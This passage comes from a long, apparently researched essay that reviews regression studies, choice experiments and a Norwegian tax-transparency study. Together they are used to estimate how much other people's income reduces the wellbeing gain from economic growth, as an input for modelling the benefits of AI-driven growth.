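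The people and their answers are the same in each regression, so the differences come entirely from the researchers' choice of comparison group. Only the age result is statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7. For region, the data are consistent with an α of either 0 or 2.

Predicted pay has a different weakness. Clark and Oswald's pay equation distinguishes 77 occupations, but their satisfaction equation distinguishes only nine. They need some such difference to separate predicted pay from the controls, though they acknowledge that it is open to objection. It assumes that a worker's detailed occupation affects satisfaction only through pay. But some jobs pay more because they are dangerous, stressful or dull. Workers in those jobs would have high predicted pay and low satisfaction even if they didn't compare themselves with anyone, so the estimate of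 α would be too high.

Education may have a similar effect. Clark and Oswald found that graduates were much less satisfied with their jobs than equally paid people with few qualifications. They cautiously interpreted this as a sign that education raises aspirations. When they controlled for education, the coefficient on reference income was still negative, but own pay was no longer statistically significant.

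A poorly chosen comparison group can also make the estimate of α too low by leaving out the people whose incomes matter. Goerke's *Direct Evidence for Income Comparisons and Subjective Well-Being across Reference Groups* used German data in which people reported how strongly they compared their incomes with those of seven groups. People who compared more with colleagues, people in the same occupation or friends were less happy, while comparison with neighbours had no clear link to happiness. Very few regressions include colleagues' incomes.

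*Reference Groups and Relative Effects on Well-Being* (Kudrna, 2023) is the broadest search for the right comparison group. Kudrna built 307 measures of how well off other people are, using income, earnings, wealth, education and unemployment, and tested them on 21,590 American adults and 10,103 English adults aged 50 and over. She dropped 113 measures because the other variables in the regression explained at least 90% of their variation.

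In the American data, only 5 of the remaining 216 tests met her strict standard for significance. In all five, wellbeing was lower when people of a similar age in the same state had higher average incomes. Many more of the English measures met the standard, but some had the opposite sign. For example, older people in England were more satisfied when others in their wealth group were doing better. The wording of the question also mattered, since 34 measures were significantly linked to one of her two life-satisfaction questions but not to the other.

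Kudrna also describes a 2015 British study in which Brown, Gray and Roberts compared methods. When they defined groups by characteristics such as age, reference income had a negative effect on life satisfaction in two types of regression, but the effect disappeared when they followed the same people over time. The cross-sectional estimates may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between people in high-earning and low-earning groups.

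Neither study gives a better value for α. But they show that relying on a single regression that happens to produce equal and opposite coefficients is risky, because researchers could reasonably have chosen many other comparison groups.

### Other people's income as good news

A trainee doctor may be pleased to learn that senior doctors earn a lot, because she expects to become one. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to being stuck in a tunnel traffic jam and seeing the next lane start to move. Kudrna lists work by Claudia Senik among the studies in which people with richer reference groups report higher wellbeing.

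Comparing age groups can test this explanation, because young people have more of their careers ahead of them. FitzRoy and colleagues (2011), in *So far so good*, used the German and British surveys and found the usual negative effect of reference income when they pooled all ages. When they split the West German sample by age, the effect was positive for people under 45 and negative for older people.

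A regression measures the sum of the two effects, so it understates the harm from comparison. Suppose own income has a coefficient of 0.5, comparison alone would give reference income a coefficient of −0.3, and the good news adds 0.2. The regression then shows −0.1 for reference income, which makes α appear to be 0.2 when it should be 0.6. The higher figure is the relevant one for AI-driven growth because models like Jones's already count people's future income, and including the pleasure of expecting it would count the same gain twice.

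The regression can't separate the two effects, so a positive coefficient among the young doesn't show that they are indifferent to their standing, and it can't show how much they care about it.

### Rank instead of average income

Boyce, Brown and Moore think people notice how many others earn more than they do and how many earn less, and doubt that people compare themselves with an average. Their measure is the share of other people in the survey with a lower income, which runs from 0 for the poorest person to 1 for the richest.

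Rank and the logarithm of income each predict life satisfaction when included alone. When both are included, rank has a coefficient of 0.302 and log income has a coefficient of −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. If only rank matters, α is exactly 1, because growth that leaves everyone in the same order changes nobody's rank.

Rank could also do better because satisfaction levels off at high incomes faster than a logarithm does, as it would if only absolute income mattered and γ were above 1. Rank levels off in a similar way, since hardly anyone in this survey earned more than £100,000, and a person at that income has almost the same rank as the highest earner, at about £485,000. Boyce and colleagues tried more flexible functions of income, and these did worse than the plain logarithm, which is some evidence against this explanation. But people's rank within their own region, age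 group, or sex and education group explained almost exactly as much as their rank among everyone in the survey. If comparison with a particular group were behind the result, choosing the right group should have helped. The overall improvement was also small. Together with the control variables, rank accounted for 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction, and the logarithm of income for 8.26%.

Boyce and Brown's results for the same people over time give a lower α. The coefficient on income is 0.044 when income is alone in the regression and 0.021 once they add rank. About half of the benefit of a raise therefore comes from moving up the ranking, which general growth can't provide, so α is roughly 0.5. The same calculation gives an α slightly above 1 when they pool everyone's answers without following individuals. The 0.5 is more credible because following individuals removes the effect of lasting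 personality differences. But it is very imprecise, because the margin of error on the 0.021 is wide enough to allow any α between 0 and 1.

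## Neighbours' earnings: Luttmer's study and later tests

People can see their neighbours' houses and cars, so neighbours are an obvious group for them to compare themselves with. When pay in an industry rises across the country, places with many workers in that industry get richer, for reasons that have little to do with how happy the residents are. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, used such changes to test whether Americans are less happy when the people around them earn more. His study is one of the best-known sources of evidence that relative income matters, and it is a better source for α than most regressions because he corrected for errors in people's reports of their own income.

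### Happiness and local pay

Luttmer's data came from a US survey that interviewed the same people in 1987–88 and 1992–94. Respondents rated how things were these days, taken all together, from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Luttmer kept people who were married or living with a partner both times and averaged the two partners' answers, which left 8,944 observations. He matched each couple to a census area of about 150,000 people.

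Luttmer's main measure of neighbours' earnings was a prediction from each area's mix of industries and occupations in 1990. He gave every worker the average pay for that kind of job in other states, so local shocks have no effect on the measure. With actual local earnings, a badly run local government that makes residents both poorer and less happy would make rich neighbours look better for people than they are.

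These are his main estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Regression | Neighbours' earnings | Own income | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other variables | −0.20 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.014) | 1.0 |
| Baseline, with many personal characteristics | −0.208 (0.052) | 0.121 (0.020) | 1.7 |
| Own income predicted from the couple's jobs | −0.279 (0.067) | 0.365 (0.100) | 0.76 |

The baseline α of 1.7, which would mean that general growth makes people less happy, is too high because the own-income coefficient behind it is too small. One reason is that the baseline controls for the value of the couple's home and whether they rent. A nice home is part of what a higher income buys, so these controls capture some of the effect of income. The coefficient on home value is 0.052. If home value rises in line with income, the combined effect is 0.173 and α falls to 1.2.

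The other reason is that people report their income inaccurately, so Luttmer dropped the housing variables and predicted each couple's income from the two partners' industries and occupations, again using national pay outside their state. The own-income coefficient tripled, and the coefficient on neighbours' earnings became more negative, which makes sense if neighbours' earnings had been a proxy for the part of a couple's income that the survey missed.

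With these estimates,

α = 0.279 / 0.365 = 0.76.

A 10% raise for everyone in the area would then improve a couple's wellbeing as much as a 2.4% raise for them alone. But both coefficients are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.36 to 1.8. This evidence fits an α of 1 well and makes an α of 0 very unlikely.

Like Clark and Oswald's predicted pay, this method assumes that occupations affect happiness only through pay. If well-paid work is also more interesting and secure, 0.365 is too high and α is too low. If it is more stressful, the opposite is true.

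The 0.76 figure also applies only to couples. When Luttmer added people without a partner, the baseline coefficient on neighbours' earnings shrank from −0.208 to −0.155. The coefficient was close to zero for people whose marital status had changed between the interviews. AI-driven growth would affect single people too, so α for the whole population is probably lower. If the neighbours' earnings coefficient in the last row of the table shrank by the same proportion and the own-income effect stayed the same, α would be 0.57.

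These figures come from the working paper. The published version, Luttmer (2005) in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, draws the same conclusions. The World Database of Happiness, a catalogue of happiness research, lists the published coefficients on neighbours' earnings to two decimal places in its entry *Study Luttmer (2005)*. The baseline is −0.21, as in the working paper, and the subgroup estimates match except for one, which differs by 0.02. The catalogue lists neither of the coefficients behind the 0.76, so that figure relies on the working paper alone.

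### Other explanations for Luttmer's result

Cheerful people might prefer to live in poorer places or cope better with them, so Luttmer compared each couple's answers across the two interviews. The coefficient on neighbours' earnings was −0.232, much the same as before, but its standard error rose to 0.135, so the estimate just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The own-income coefficient in this regression was 0.053 with a standard error of 0.052, which is too imprecise to give a value of α.

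Luttmer also ran a stricter test that followed only couples who had stayed in the same area, so their neighbours' predicted earnings could change only through national trends in pay. The coefficient was 0.212 with a standard error of 1.421, so this test has almost no power. The evidence in his study comes mainly from comparing different places, and his careful measure of local earnings doesn't remove lasting differences between them. It helps that the coefficient was still −0.189 when he compared only couples in the same state at the same time, adjusting for living in a city and for the city's size.

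Local prices are a more serious problem, because expensive areas have high earners and a couple on $50,000 can buy less there. To test this, Luttmer replaced household income and home value with the national pay for the couple's jobs. He reasoned that employers in expensive places have to pay more for the same work, so national pay is a better guide to what a couple can buy. The coefficient on neighbours' earnings shrank to −0.123 but was still significant.

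Dividing this by the own-income coefficient of 0.365 gives an α of 0.34. That is probably too low, because it treats all of the extra local pay for the same job as compensation for higher prices. Some of it may be real extra income, and neighbours must also spend some of their extra pay on higher prices, so the true gap in living standards is smaller than it looks. Still, prices could account for a good part of the 0.76. But neighbours' earnings affected renters and homeowners about equally (−0.191 and −0.235), whereas rising house prices should hurt renters more.

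Richer surroundings might also change how people use the happiness scale, so Luttmer looked for outcomes that are less open to rescaling:

- Couples with richer neighbours worried more often that their income would not cover their bills. On a five-point scale, the coefficient was 0.221 for neighbours' earnings and −0.388 for own income, so α would be 0.57.
- They also quarrelled more about money, with coefficients of 0.129 and −0.104, which puts α at 1.2. They did not quarrel significantly more about sex, in-laws, their children or time together.
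- They had no more symptoms of depression, such as poor appetite and restless sleep. But this estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with any α between 0 and 1.

The quarrels about money are the best evidence against rescaling, since people are reporting how often they quarrelled. But high local prices could cause both the quarrels and the worries about money, so we can't conclude from these outcomes that comparison is the cause.

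The results on contact between neighbours are better evidence on that point. The coefficient on neighbours' earnings was −0.314 for people who socialised with a neighbour at least once a month and −0.121 for everyone else, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). Socialising with relatives, colleagues or friends from elsewhere did not significantly change the coefficient. It is hard to see why high prices or poor local services would bother people more when they know their neighbours. Luttmer's estimates also suggest that neighbours with a similar level of education matter more than others, but these estimates are too imprecise to add much.

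### Close neighbours and wider regions

Luttmer's areas each have about as many people as a small city. Later researchers with larger samples found that the effect depends on the size of the area. Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2017), in *Local neighbors as positives, regional neighbors as negatives*, used about 438,000 Gallup interviews from 2011 and 2012. Respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10, with 10 as the best possible life. The researchers measured median income in the respondent's ZIP code, which has about 7,500 people on average, and in the metropolitan area, which has about 850,000.

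With all three incomes in one regression, the coefficient was 0.335 on own income, 0.062 on ZIP code income and −0.173 on metropolitan income. So people rated their lives more highly when their close neighbours were richer and less highly when their region was richer. General growth raises incomes in both, so the two effects have to be added:

α = (0.173 − 0.062) / 0.335 = 0.33.

This is less than half of Luttmer's 0.76, but the two studies find similar effects of other people's income. In standard deviations of people's answers, the effect is −0.09 for metropolitan income in the Gallup data and −0.11 for neighbours' earnings in Luttmer's sample with single people included. The own-income coefficient, before any correction for misreporting, is twice as large in the Gallup data, which lowers α.

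The wording of the question matters as well. Gallup also asked whether people had felt happy, worried or stressed the day before. Comparison seems to matter more for some of these feelings than for people's overall judgement of their lives:

| Outcome | Effect of own income | Effect of everyone else's income | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luttmer: happiness, couples | 0.365 | −0.279 | 0.76 |
| Luttmer: money worries | −0.388 | 0.221 | 0.57 |
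| Ifcher and colleagues: ladder | 0.335 | −0.111 | 0.33 |
| Ifcher and colleagues: happy yesterday | 0.031 | −0.021 | 0.68 |
| Ifcher and colleagues: worried yesterday | −0.055 | 0.030 | 0.55 |
| Ifcher and colleagues: stressed yesterday | −0.042 | 0.013 | 0.31 |

Ifcher and colleagues describe similar results from Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone, who used Gallup data differently. They compared the link between income and wellbeing across individuals with the link between average income and average wellbeing across areas. For the ladder, the link was at most about 20% weaker across areas, which implies an α of no more than 0.2. For happiness the day before, average state income had no significant link, which implies an α near 1.

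Brodeur and Flèche (2017), in *Neighbors' Income, Public Goods and Well-Being*, found the same reversal in a US government health survey. Life satisfaction was higher in richer ZIP codes and lower in richer counties, metropolitan areas and states. Each effect was at most about a quarter the size of the own-income effect. Because the effects have opposite signs, they would cancel much of each other if incomes rose everywhere, so this survey gives an α close to 0 if close neighbours and the wider county are given equal weight.

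At still smaller scales the findings don't form a clear pattern. An earlier version of their paper, *Where the Streets Have a Name* (2013), included data from Somerville, Massachusetts, where people were less satisfied if the residents of their street were richer. Other researchers found that Danes were more satisfied with their finances in richer neighbourhoods of about 600 households, that Germans' life satisfaction had no link to incomes in their postal areas of about 9,000 people, and that West Germans were less satisfied on richer streets. In South Africa, Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found that people were more satisfied in richer communities of about 3,000.

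Neighbours may also be the wrong comparison group. *Where the streets have no name* (2014) used the American Life Panel, a representative group of Americans who regularly answer questions online. It found that people's own income mattered for their happiness. Incomes in their ZIP code or in a census area like Luttmer's had no effect, but the median income of people their own age had a consistently negative one. Respondents also said they were much more likely to compare their incomes with those of family, friends, colleagues and people their age than with those of people on their street or in their town. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Who are the Joneses?*, an article on the same research, therefore concludes that studies of geographical areas are probably misleading.

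The panel's null result for neighbours is weak evidence for a low α, because people who compare themselves with their colleagues still lose something when everyone's income rises. Respondents who thought their neighbours earned more were happier but less satisfied with their own incomes. Higher-earning neighbours may bring benefits that make people happier overall, even while comparison makes their own incomes seem worse.

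### Which effects of local income belong in α

Ifcher and colleagues divide the effect of neighbours' income on wellbeing into four parts:

effect of neighbours' income = amenities + prices + expectations + direct effect.

The direct effect is how people feel about other people's incomes, including envy and pleasure at their neighbours' good fortune. A regression on local income measures the combined effect. α for AI-driven growth should include only effects that would remain if the whole economy grew and that aren't already in Jones's models.

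**Amenities.** Rich areas tend to have less crime, better services and nicer surroundings. Brodeur and Flèche found that the benefit of living in a richer ZIP code disappeared once they controlled for local conditions. Unemployment, crime and poverty explained the benefit, but the numbers of schools and health facilities did not. In the mid-1990s a US experiment called Moving to Opportunity offered vouchers to randomly chosen families in poor areas to help them move. Ifcher and colleagues report that families who moved to less poor areas had no higher incomes fifteen years later but rated their lives much more highly. The gain from a neighbourhood poverty rate one standard deviation lower was about as large as the gain from a 67% rise in income.

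α should exclude the value of amenities. If consumption in Jones's models stands for everything that growth provides, it already includes better hospitals and safer streets, so subtracting their value from α would count them twice. Some of these benefits might not come with growth. A neighbourhood can have less poverty than others because poor people live elsewhere, and not every neighbourhood can have that advantage. Amenities make rich neighbours look more attractive, so leaving their effect in the estimate makes α too low.

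**Prices.** When Ifcher and colleagues added median rents to the ladder regression, the coefficient on metropolitan income went from −0.173 to 0.009. They conclude that the cost of living explains why people in richer regions rate their lives lower. Growth in Jones's models is already adjusted for inflation, so α should also exclude this effect, which would otherwise make it too high.

But controlling for rent may remove too much of the effect. Rents are high largely because residents are rich, so the two are hard to separate in the regression, and the standard error on metropolitan income nearly doubles. Other evidence suggests prices are only part of the explanation. Brodeur and Flèche controlled for housing prices and still found a negative effect at the county level. In Luttmer's test for prices, about 60% of his baseline effect remained.

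**Expectations.** Richer neighbours may lead people to expect a higher income themselves, or to fear that others are taking their share. As in the earlier regressions, α should exclude these effects, because Jones's models already count future income. The Gallup survey also asked people where on the ladder they expected to be in five years. When Ifcher and colleagues added the answers to the regression, the coefficient on metropolitan income changed only from −0.173 to −0.194.

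The **direct effect** does belong in α, including any pleasure people take in their neighbours doing well, which works in the opposite direction to envy. If people feel this pleasure, they will also be pleased when everyone does well, and that makes general growth more valuable. Kingdon and Knight thought this pleasure best explained their South African results, although they could not rule out unmeasured amenities.

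Ifcher and colleagues tried to isolate the direct effect by controlling for the other three at once. The coefficient was then 0.008 on ZIP code income, −0.046 on metropolitan income and 0.239 on own income. These coefficients give an α of 0.16, with a margin of error from slightly below 0 to about 0.5. They conclude that either people don't compare themselves with their neighbours, or the harm from comparison and the pleasure in others' success cancel out.

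The 0.16 is probably too low, because some of the controls would absorb part of the effect of comparison. Ifcher and colleagues measured amenities by the average ladder rating of other people in the area. If rich surroundings make everyone there feel poorer, those ratings are lower too, and the regression attributes the effect to the ratings instead of the incomes. Controlling for expected position in five years creates a similar problem, since people who feel poor next to their neighbours may be gloomier about the future. That control also absorbs part of the benefit of own income, whose coefficient drops from 0.335 to 0.239.

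Without controls, the estimate includes the effects of prices and amenities, but a full set of controls also removes some of the comparison effect. In the ladder data, α is 0.33 without the controls and 0.16 with them. In Luttmer's data, it is 0.76 before allowing for prices and at least 0.34 after. The two sets of results still differ, but neither supports the idea that neighbours' earnings cancel out the whole benefit of a raise.

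All of these estimates also leave out comparisons with people who live elsewhere. If a worker in Ohio compares herself with the average American or with people on television, their incomes are the same whether she lives in a rich area or a poor one, so a regression that compares places within one country can't detect the effect. The same is true of family and friends who live further away, and the American Life Panel respondents said they compared themselves with family and friends much more than with neighbours. National growth would raise all of these people's incomes at once, so even a perfect estimate of the direct effect of neighbours' income could be lower than the α that matters for AI-driven growth.

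## Choices between imagined societies

All the estimates so far depend on guesses about whose incomes people compare with their own. Stated-choice experiments avoid this by asking people to choose between two imaginary societies. In one, they have more money but earn less than most people, and in the other, they have less money but a higher position. Prices are the same in both, so people who choose the higher position give up purchasing power for it.

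The average α is around 0.5 in most of these experiments. But few respondents have an α close to the average, and their answers depend heavily on how researchers set up the question.

### One question about $50,000 and $100,000

In a well-known study published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 a year where others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earn $200,000.

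With logarithmic utility, someone who finds the two equally attractive gets the same value of c/C^α from each. The second society doubles her own income and multiplies everyone else's by eight, so

α = log 2 / log 8 = 1/3.

Some economists assume instead that people subtract a fraction α of other people's income from their own. She is then indifferent when 50,000 − 25,000α equals 100,000 − 200,000α, which gives

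α = 50,000 / 175,000 = 0.29.

Anyone who prefers the $50,000 has an α above these values. According to Alpizar and colleagues, 48% of the American students who answered preferred it, so the median α was just under one third. A single question can't show how far each person's α is from the threshold, so the mean could be anything from 0.16 to 0.65 if everyone's α is between 0 and 1.

### Repeated choices for a grandchild

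Asking the same person several questions narrows the range of α. In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) did this by asking Swedish students in which society an imaginary grandchild would be most content. In one pair of societies, the grandchild earned $2,500 a month where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 where the average was $2,000. Choosing the second society implies an α above 0.21.

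Most of the students cared about relative income, and most of them also cared about absolute income. Alpizar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Swedish study, say its results agree perfectly with the 48% from the American question, which puts the Swedish median near one third as well. The ratio of own to average income also fitted the Swedish answers better than the difference between the two.

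Alpizar and colleagues then used a similar design with 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. They had the students choose for an imagined grandchild, to help them put aside their own circumstances, and repeatedly told them to pick what was best for the grandchild, not the better society overall. In society A the grandchild always earned 300,000 colones a month, about $1,000, and the average income was 360,000. In society B the average was always 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from one question to the next. The shares below leave out the 13.5% of students who switched from A back to B as B got worse.

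| Grandchild's income in society B | α of someone who is indifferent | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 78% |
| 285,000 | 0.125 | 57% |
| 270,000 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 245,000 | 0.5 | 43% |
| 220,000 | 0.75 | 35% |
| 210,000 | 0.9 | 34% |
| 200,000 | 1 | 31% |

The median α is between 0.25 and 0.5. The mean is 0.45 if wellbeing depends on the ratio of one's own income to others', or 0.40 if it depends on one's own income minus a fraction of others'.

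More than half of the students gave the same answer to all seven questions. About 22% always chose A, even in the first question, where the grandchild earns 300,000 in both societies but everyone else is richer in A. These students may have been thinking about society as a whole despite the instructions.

The 31% who always chose B are more important and harder to understand. In the last question, the grandchild earns a third less in B than in A but is 17% below the average in both. Someone who cares only about the ratio to the average would be indifferent. B is better only for someone who cares almost entirely about the gap in colones, which is 40,000 in B and 60,000 in A. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some students used a simple rule to save effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who do or don't care about status.

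These 31% account for about 70% of the mean. Leaving out everyone who gave the same answer throughout lowers the mean from 0.45 to 0.30. The mean matters more than the median because, with logarithmic utility, the average gain from general growth is proportional to 1 minus the mean α. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether the students who always chose position reported their real preferences.

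### Swedish adults of different ages

Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, put similar questions to a random sample of Swedes and concluded that income is highly positional on average. Akay and Martinsson (2012), in *Positional Concerns through the Life Cycle*, reanalysed the same data and reported the wording. Respondents chose between two societies for a relative living two generations in the future. In the income question with the lowest threshold, the relative earned 27,000 kronor a month after tax in one society, where the average was 30,000, and 25,250 in the other, where the average was 22,950. Someone indifferent between the two has an α of 0.25. Two more questions had thresholds of 0.5 and about 0.75.

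The shares choosing the higher position were 76%, 53% and 48%, so the median was between 0.5 and 0.75. To get a mean, we can place each person in the middle of the interval that their answers imply:

0.24 × 0.125 + 0.23 × 0.375 + 0.05 × 0.625 + 0.48 × 0.875 = 0.57.

This is only approximate, because nearly half of the sample chose position every time and could have any α above 0.75. Depending on where people fall within the intervals, the mean could be as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.69.

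Older Swedes chose position more often. At the 0.25 threshold, 83% of people over 60 chose it, compared with 61% of people under 40. Akay and Martinsson compared this with about 150,000 answers on life satisfaction from German surveys between 1984 and 2009. In one of their regressions, the coefficient on reference income rose from −0.43 for people in their seventies to 0.13 for people in their twenties.

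Young people may take others' high incomes as good news about their own prospects. That could explain the German result but not the Swedish choices, because the researchers fixed both incomes and nobody's prospects depended on the average. So young people may really care less about position. If they do, experiments with students underestimate α for the population.

But a single survey can't separate the effect of age from the effect of when people were born. Akay and Martinsson also found a different pattern in British data on mental health, where comparison mattered most in middle age. In a later American experiment, age made no significant difference to choices about income.

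### Newer surveys

Akay, Karabulut and Terzioğlu (2019), in *Standing in Others' Shoes*, used the Swedish design with students at Istanbul University in 2014. Among the 224 with usable answers, 61%, 52% and 43% chose the society with the better relative position at α thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The midpoint method gives a mean α of 0.52. The Turkish and Costa Rican results suggest that concern for position is not limited to the richest countries. But both samples were university students, and Akay and Martinsson describe the wider evidence from developing and transition countries as more mixed.

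The American experiment, Mageli's *Levels and Subjects* (2021), was preregistered and collected 1,119 complete answers from an online panel. Each person answered one question about income by choosing among three societies. In the version with the lowest incomes, they could earn $2,000 a month where the average was $2,300, $1,700 where the average was $1,400, or $1,700 where the average was also $1,700. Other versions multiplied all these amounts by two or four. Across all versions, about 43% chose to earn more than average, 32% chose the highest income, and 25% chose equality.

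In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) surveyed 1,552 German adults in December 2022, compared with 335 Swedes in the 2007 study. Respondents could choose to receive €3,000 a month where others receive €2,000, choose €4,000 where others receive €6,000, or state no preference. Only 33% chose €3,000.

These surveys are hard to reconcile if each person has a fixed α, because the threshold was almost the same in Germany and Sweden, but the share choosing position was more than twice as high in Sweden. The table compares one question from each survey, with the average income in brackets.

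| Survey | More money | Higher position | Income given up | α if indifferent | Chose higher position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsson and colleagues, Sweden | 27,000 (30,000) kronor | 25,250 (22,950) kronor | 6% | 0.25 | 76% |
| Alpizar and colleagues, Costa Rica | 300,000 (360,000) colones | 270,000 (240,000) colones | 10% | 0.25 | 52% |
| Mageli, United States | $2,000 ($2,300) | $1,700 ($1,400) | 15% | 0.33 | 40% |
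| Behringer and colleagues, Germany | €4,000 (€6,000) | €3,000 (€2,000) | 25% | 0.26 | 33% |
| Solnick and Hemenway (1998), United States | $100,000 ($200,000) | $50,000 ($25,000) | 50% | 0.33 | 48% |

In the first four rows, fewer people choose position as it costs them a larger share of their income, even though the threshold hardly changes. This may be because people will give up a little income to be above average but don't care much how far above it they are. If so, questions with small differences in income produce a higher α than questions with large differences.

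The 1998 question doesn't fit this pattern. But a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias quotes 33% for the same question. The figure apparently comes from a later survey, Solnick and Hemenway (2005), *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*. The surveys also differ in country, in whether people chose for themselves, and in whether they could decline to choose, so we can't tell from the table which of these differences matters.

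### Do people care more about position when they are richer?

The AI scenarios involve much higher incomes, so it matters whether α changes as people get richer. In form A of the utility function, α stays constant, so multiplying every income in a question by four shouldn't change anyone's choice. In form C, and in form B when γ is above 1, more people should choose position as incomes rise.

Mageli randomly varied the income levels. The share choosing position on income was 40% at the lowest incomes, 43% when all incomes were twice as high, and 45% when they were four times as high. After adjusting for respondents' characteristics, the gap between the lowest and highest levels was 9 percentage points and statistically significant. The change was larger in the Overcoming Bias comment, where the share choosing position rose from 33% to 48% when all the amounts in the $50,000 question were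 four times as high.

This is modest evidence against form A. But the Costa Rican students with richer parents were less concerned about position. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that people from rich families may compare themselves with other rich people. That would make the national average matter less to them, but not relative income in general. None of the experiments comes close to the 55-fold rise in consumption in Jones's model, so they can't show what happens to α at such incomes.

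### Imaginary stakes

Respondents don't have to live in the society they choose. Mageli paid them all the same whatever they answered, and recommends repeating the experiment with real stakes. People often overstate what they would pay for something when they don't have to pay, and if respondents did the same here, the estimate of α is too high.

The questions may also make position seem more important than it is in everyday life. Alpizar and colleagues point out that everything is equally visible in an experiment, so their results may exaggerate concern about things that other people rarely see, such as insurance. The same could apply to income, because respondents see the average next to their own income, while few people know exactly what others earn.

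A different problem would make the estimate of α too low. A person who earns €4,000 may spend most of her time with people who earn about the same, even where the average is €6,000. A respondent who imagines this sees little difference in her position between the two societies and chooses the one where she earns more. But general growth would raise her friends' incomes too, so comparing herself with them would still take away part of the benefit.

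Behringer and colleagues tested whether these choices are related to how much people compare themselves with others. They measured comparison on a scale from 1 to 7, based on how far people agreed with three statements, such as that they often compare their popularity with other people's. Each extra point went with a 3.7 percentage point higher chance of choosing relative position on income, after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. This is good evidence that the choices are not just noise. But both measures are self-reports from the same survey, and the link is little help in estimating how much money people would really give up.

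### Envy and the grandchild

People may not want to admit that they would rather others had less. That would make estimates of α too low when people choose for themselves, which is one reason to ask them to choose for a grandchild instead. Mageli tested this by randomly assigning people to one of the two versions. On income, 39% of those choosing for themselves chose position, compared with 46% of those choosing for a grandchild, a statistically significant difference.

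This is what we would expect if some people hide their envy, but there are other explanations. Alpizar and colleagues note that respondents know nothing about an imaginary grandchild's tastes, so they may answer according to what they think makes people in general content. If they believe others care more about status than they do themselves, the grandchild version overestimates α. Either way, the difference is small compared with the differences between surveys.

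Envy may also not be the only motive. Akay and colleagues found that 58% of students who scored high on a test of empathy chose a higher relative income over a higher absolute one, against 45% of those who scored low. They suggest that people who can more easily imagine the pleasure of earning more are also more troubled when others earn more than they do. Empathic students were less likely to seek a better position on working hours or poverty rates.

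### Students as respondents

Students are cheap to recruit, but most have little experience of earning a living. Their answers also vary by subject. In Costa Rica, students of economics, law and the social sciences were 11 to 19 percentage points more likely to have an α above 0.75 than students of technology and the natural sciences. The students had just started their degrees, so Alpizar and colleagues think the gap reflects who chooses each subject rather than what the courses teach. The average α in a student sample therefore depends partly on which courses the researchers recruit from.

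Surveys of the general population don't consistently show more or less concern for position than surveys of students. The Swedish adults had a higher average α than the Costa Rican or Turkish students, but the German adults chose position less often than any other group in the table. Surveys of adults differ from each other as much as they differ from surveys of students, so the use of students is probably not the main weakness of this evidence.

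### Reasons other than wellbeing

Some people may choose the society with lower incomes because they dislike inequality or worry about the environment. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala found that their students were fairly averse to inequality, even apart from their concern for relative income. The 25% of Mageli's respondents who chose equality are a good example. In the version with the lowest incomes, they accepted $1,700 a month, giving up $300, to avoid earning less than others. They also turned down a society where they would have earned the same $1,700 and others would have earned less.

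Mageli counts the respondents who chose equality as unconcerned about position. That may be wrong, because they could hate being behind and get nothing from being ahead, like the West Germans in Ferrer-i-Carbonell's regressions. If a survey offered them only the other two societies, many might choose $1,700 over $2,000, and the share choosing position could be as high as 68% instead of 43%. If they chose equality because they think it is fair, their choice is weak evidence about α. Surveys with only two options cannot separate these people from other respondents.

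Behringer and colleagues also tested other motives. People who feel poor might choose more money whatever others earn, and people who think growth harms the environment might prefer lower incomes for everyone. When the researchers added measures of satisfaction with income and leisure, belief in hard work, and views on growth and the environment, the effect of the comparison scale on income choices barely changed, from 3.7 to 4.0 percentage points. People who were more satisfied with their incomes were slightly more likely to choose position over more money, so the need for money may hide some concern about position among those who have less.

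A person with a high position can also outbid others for the best house or school, even if ordinary goods cost the same in both societies. If people choose position for this reason, it should count towards α, because general growth can't give everyone the best house. But some respondents may not believe that prices would stay the same. A person might turn down €4,000 because she expects everything to be expensive where others earn €6,000. Like the effect of local prices in the studies of neighbours, this should not count towards α, and it would make the estimates too high.

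Finally, people may want a high position even if it wouldn't make them happier, or may misjudge how much happier it would make them. The grandchild questions are meant to avoid this by asking where the grandchild would be "most content", while Behringer and colleagues asked which world people would prefer to live in. Which wording is better depends on what the models should measure. Jones's value of a year of life also comes from people's choices, so an α based on preferences is consistent with it. If the goal is to measure how satisfied people would be after everyone became richer, people's mistakes about how position affects their satisfaction would bias α, and more choices between imagined societies would not reveal those mistakes.

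## Natural experiments with pay disclosure, lotteries and spending

People who choose between imagined societies are only predicting how their position would affect them. Researchers can observe how wellbeing responds when an event outside people's control changes others' incomes or what people know about them. These events avoid a weakness of Luttmer's study of neighbours, in which people had partly chosen where they lived. They show that comparison affects wellbeing, but only one gives a useful lower bound on α.

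### Norwegian tax records

Tax records in Norway have long been public, but in 2001 they became easily accessible online, so anyone could look up what a neighbour or colleague earned. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, reasoned that if people care about relative income, easier access should widen the gap in wellbeing between rich and poor. He tested this with surveys from 1985 to 2013, using several methods that included comparing people with better and worse internet access. The gap in happiness grew by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

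Publishing the records didn't raise or lower anyone's income directly. The wider gap could come from people learning where they stood, or from knowing that others could now see what they earned. Both belong in α, because general growth leaves everyone in the same place in the ranking. If the gap in happiness was 1 before 2001 and 1.29 afterwards, at least 0.29 of the later gap comes from relative income, so

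α ≥ 0.29 / 1.29 = 0.22.

For life satisfaction the bound is 0.21/1.21 = 0.17.

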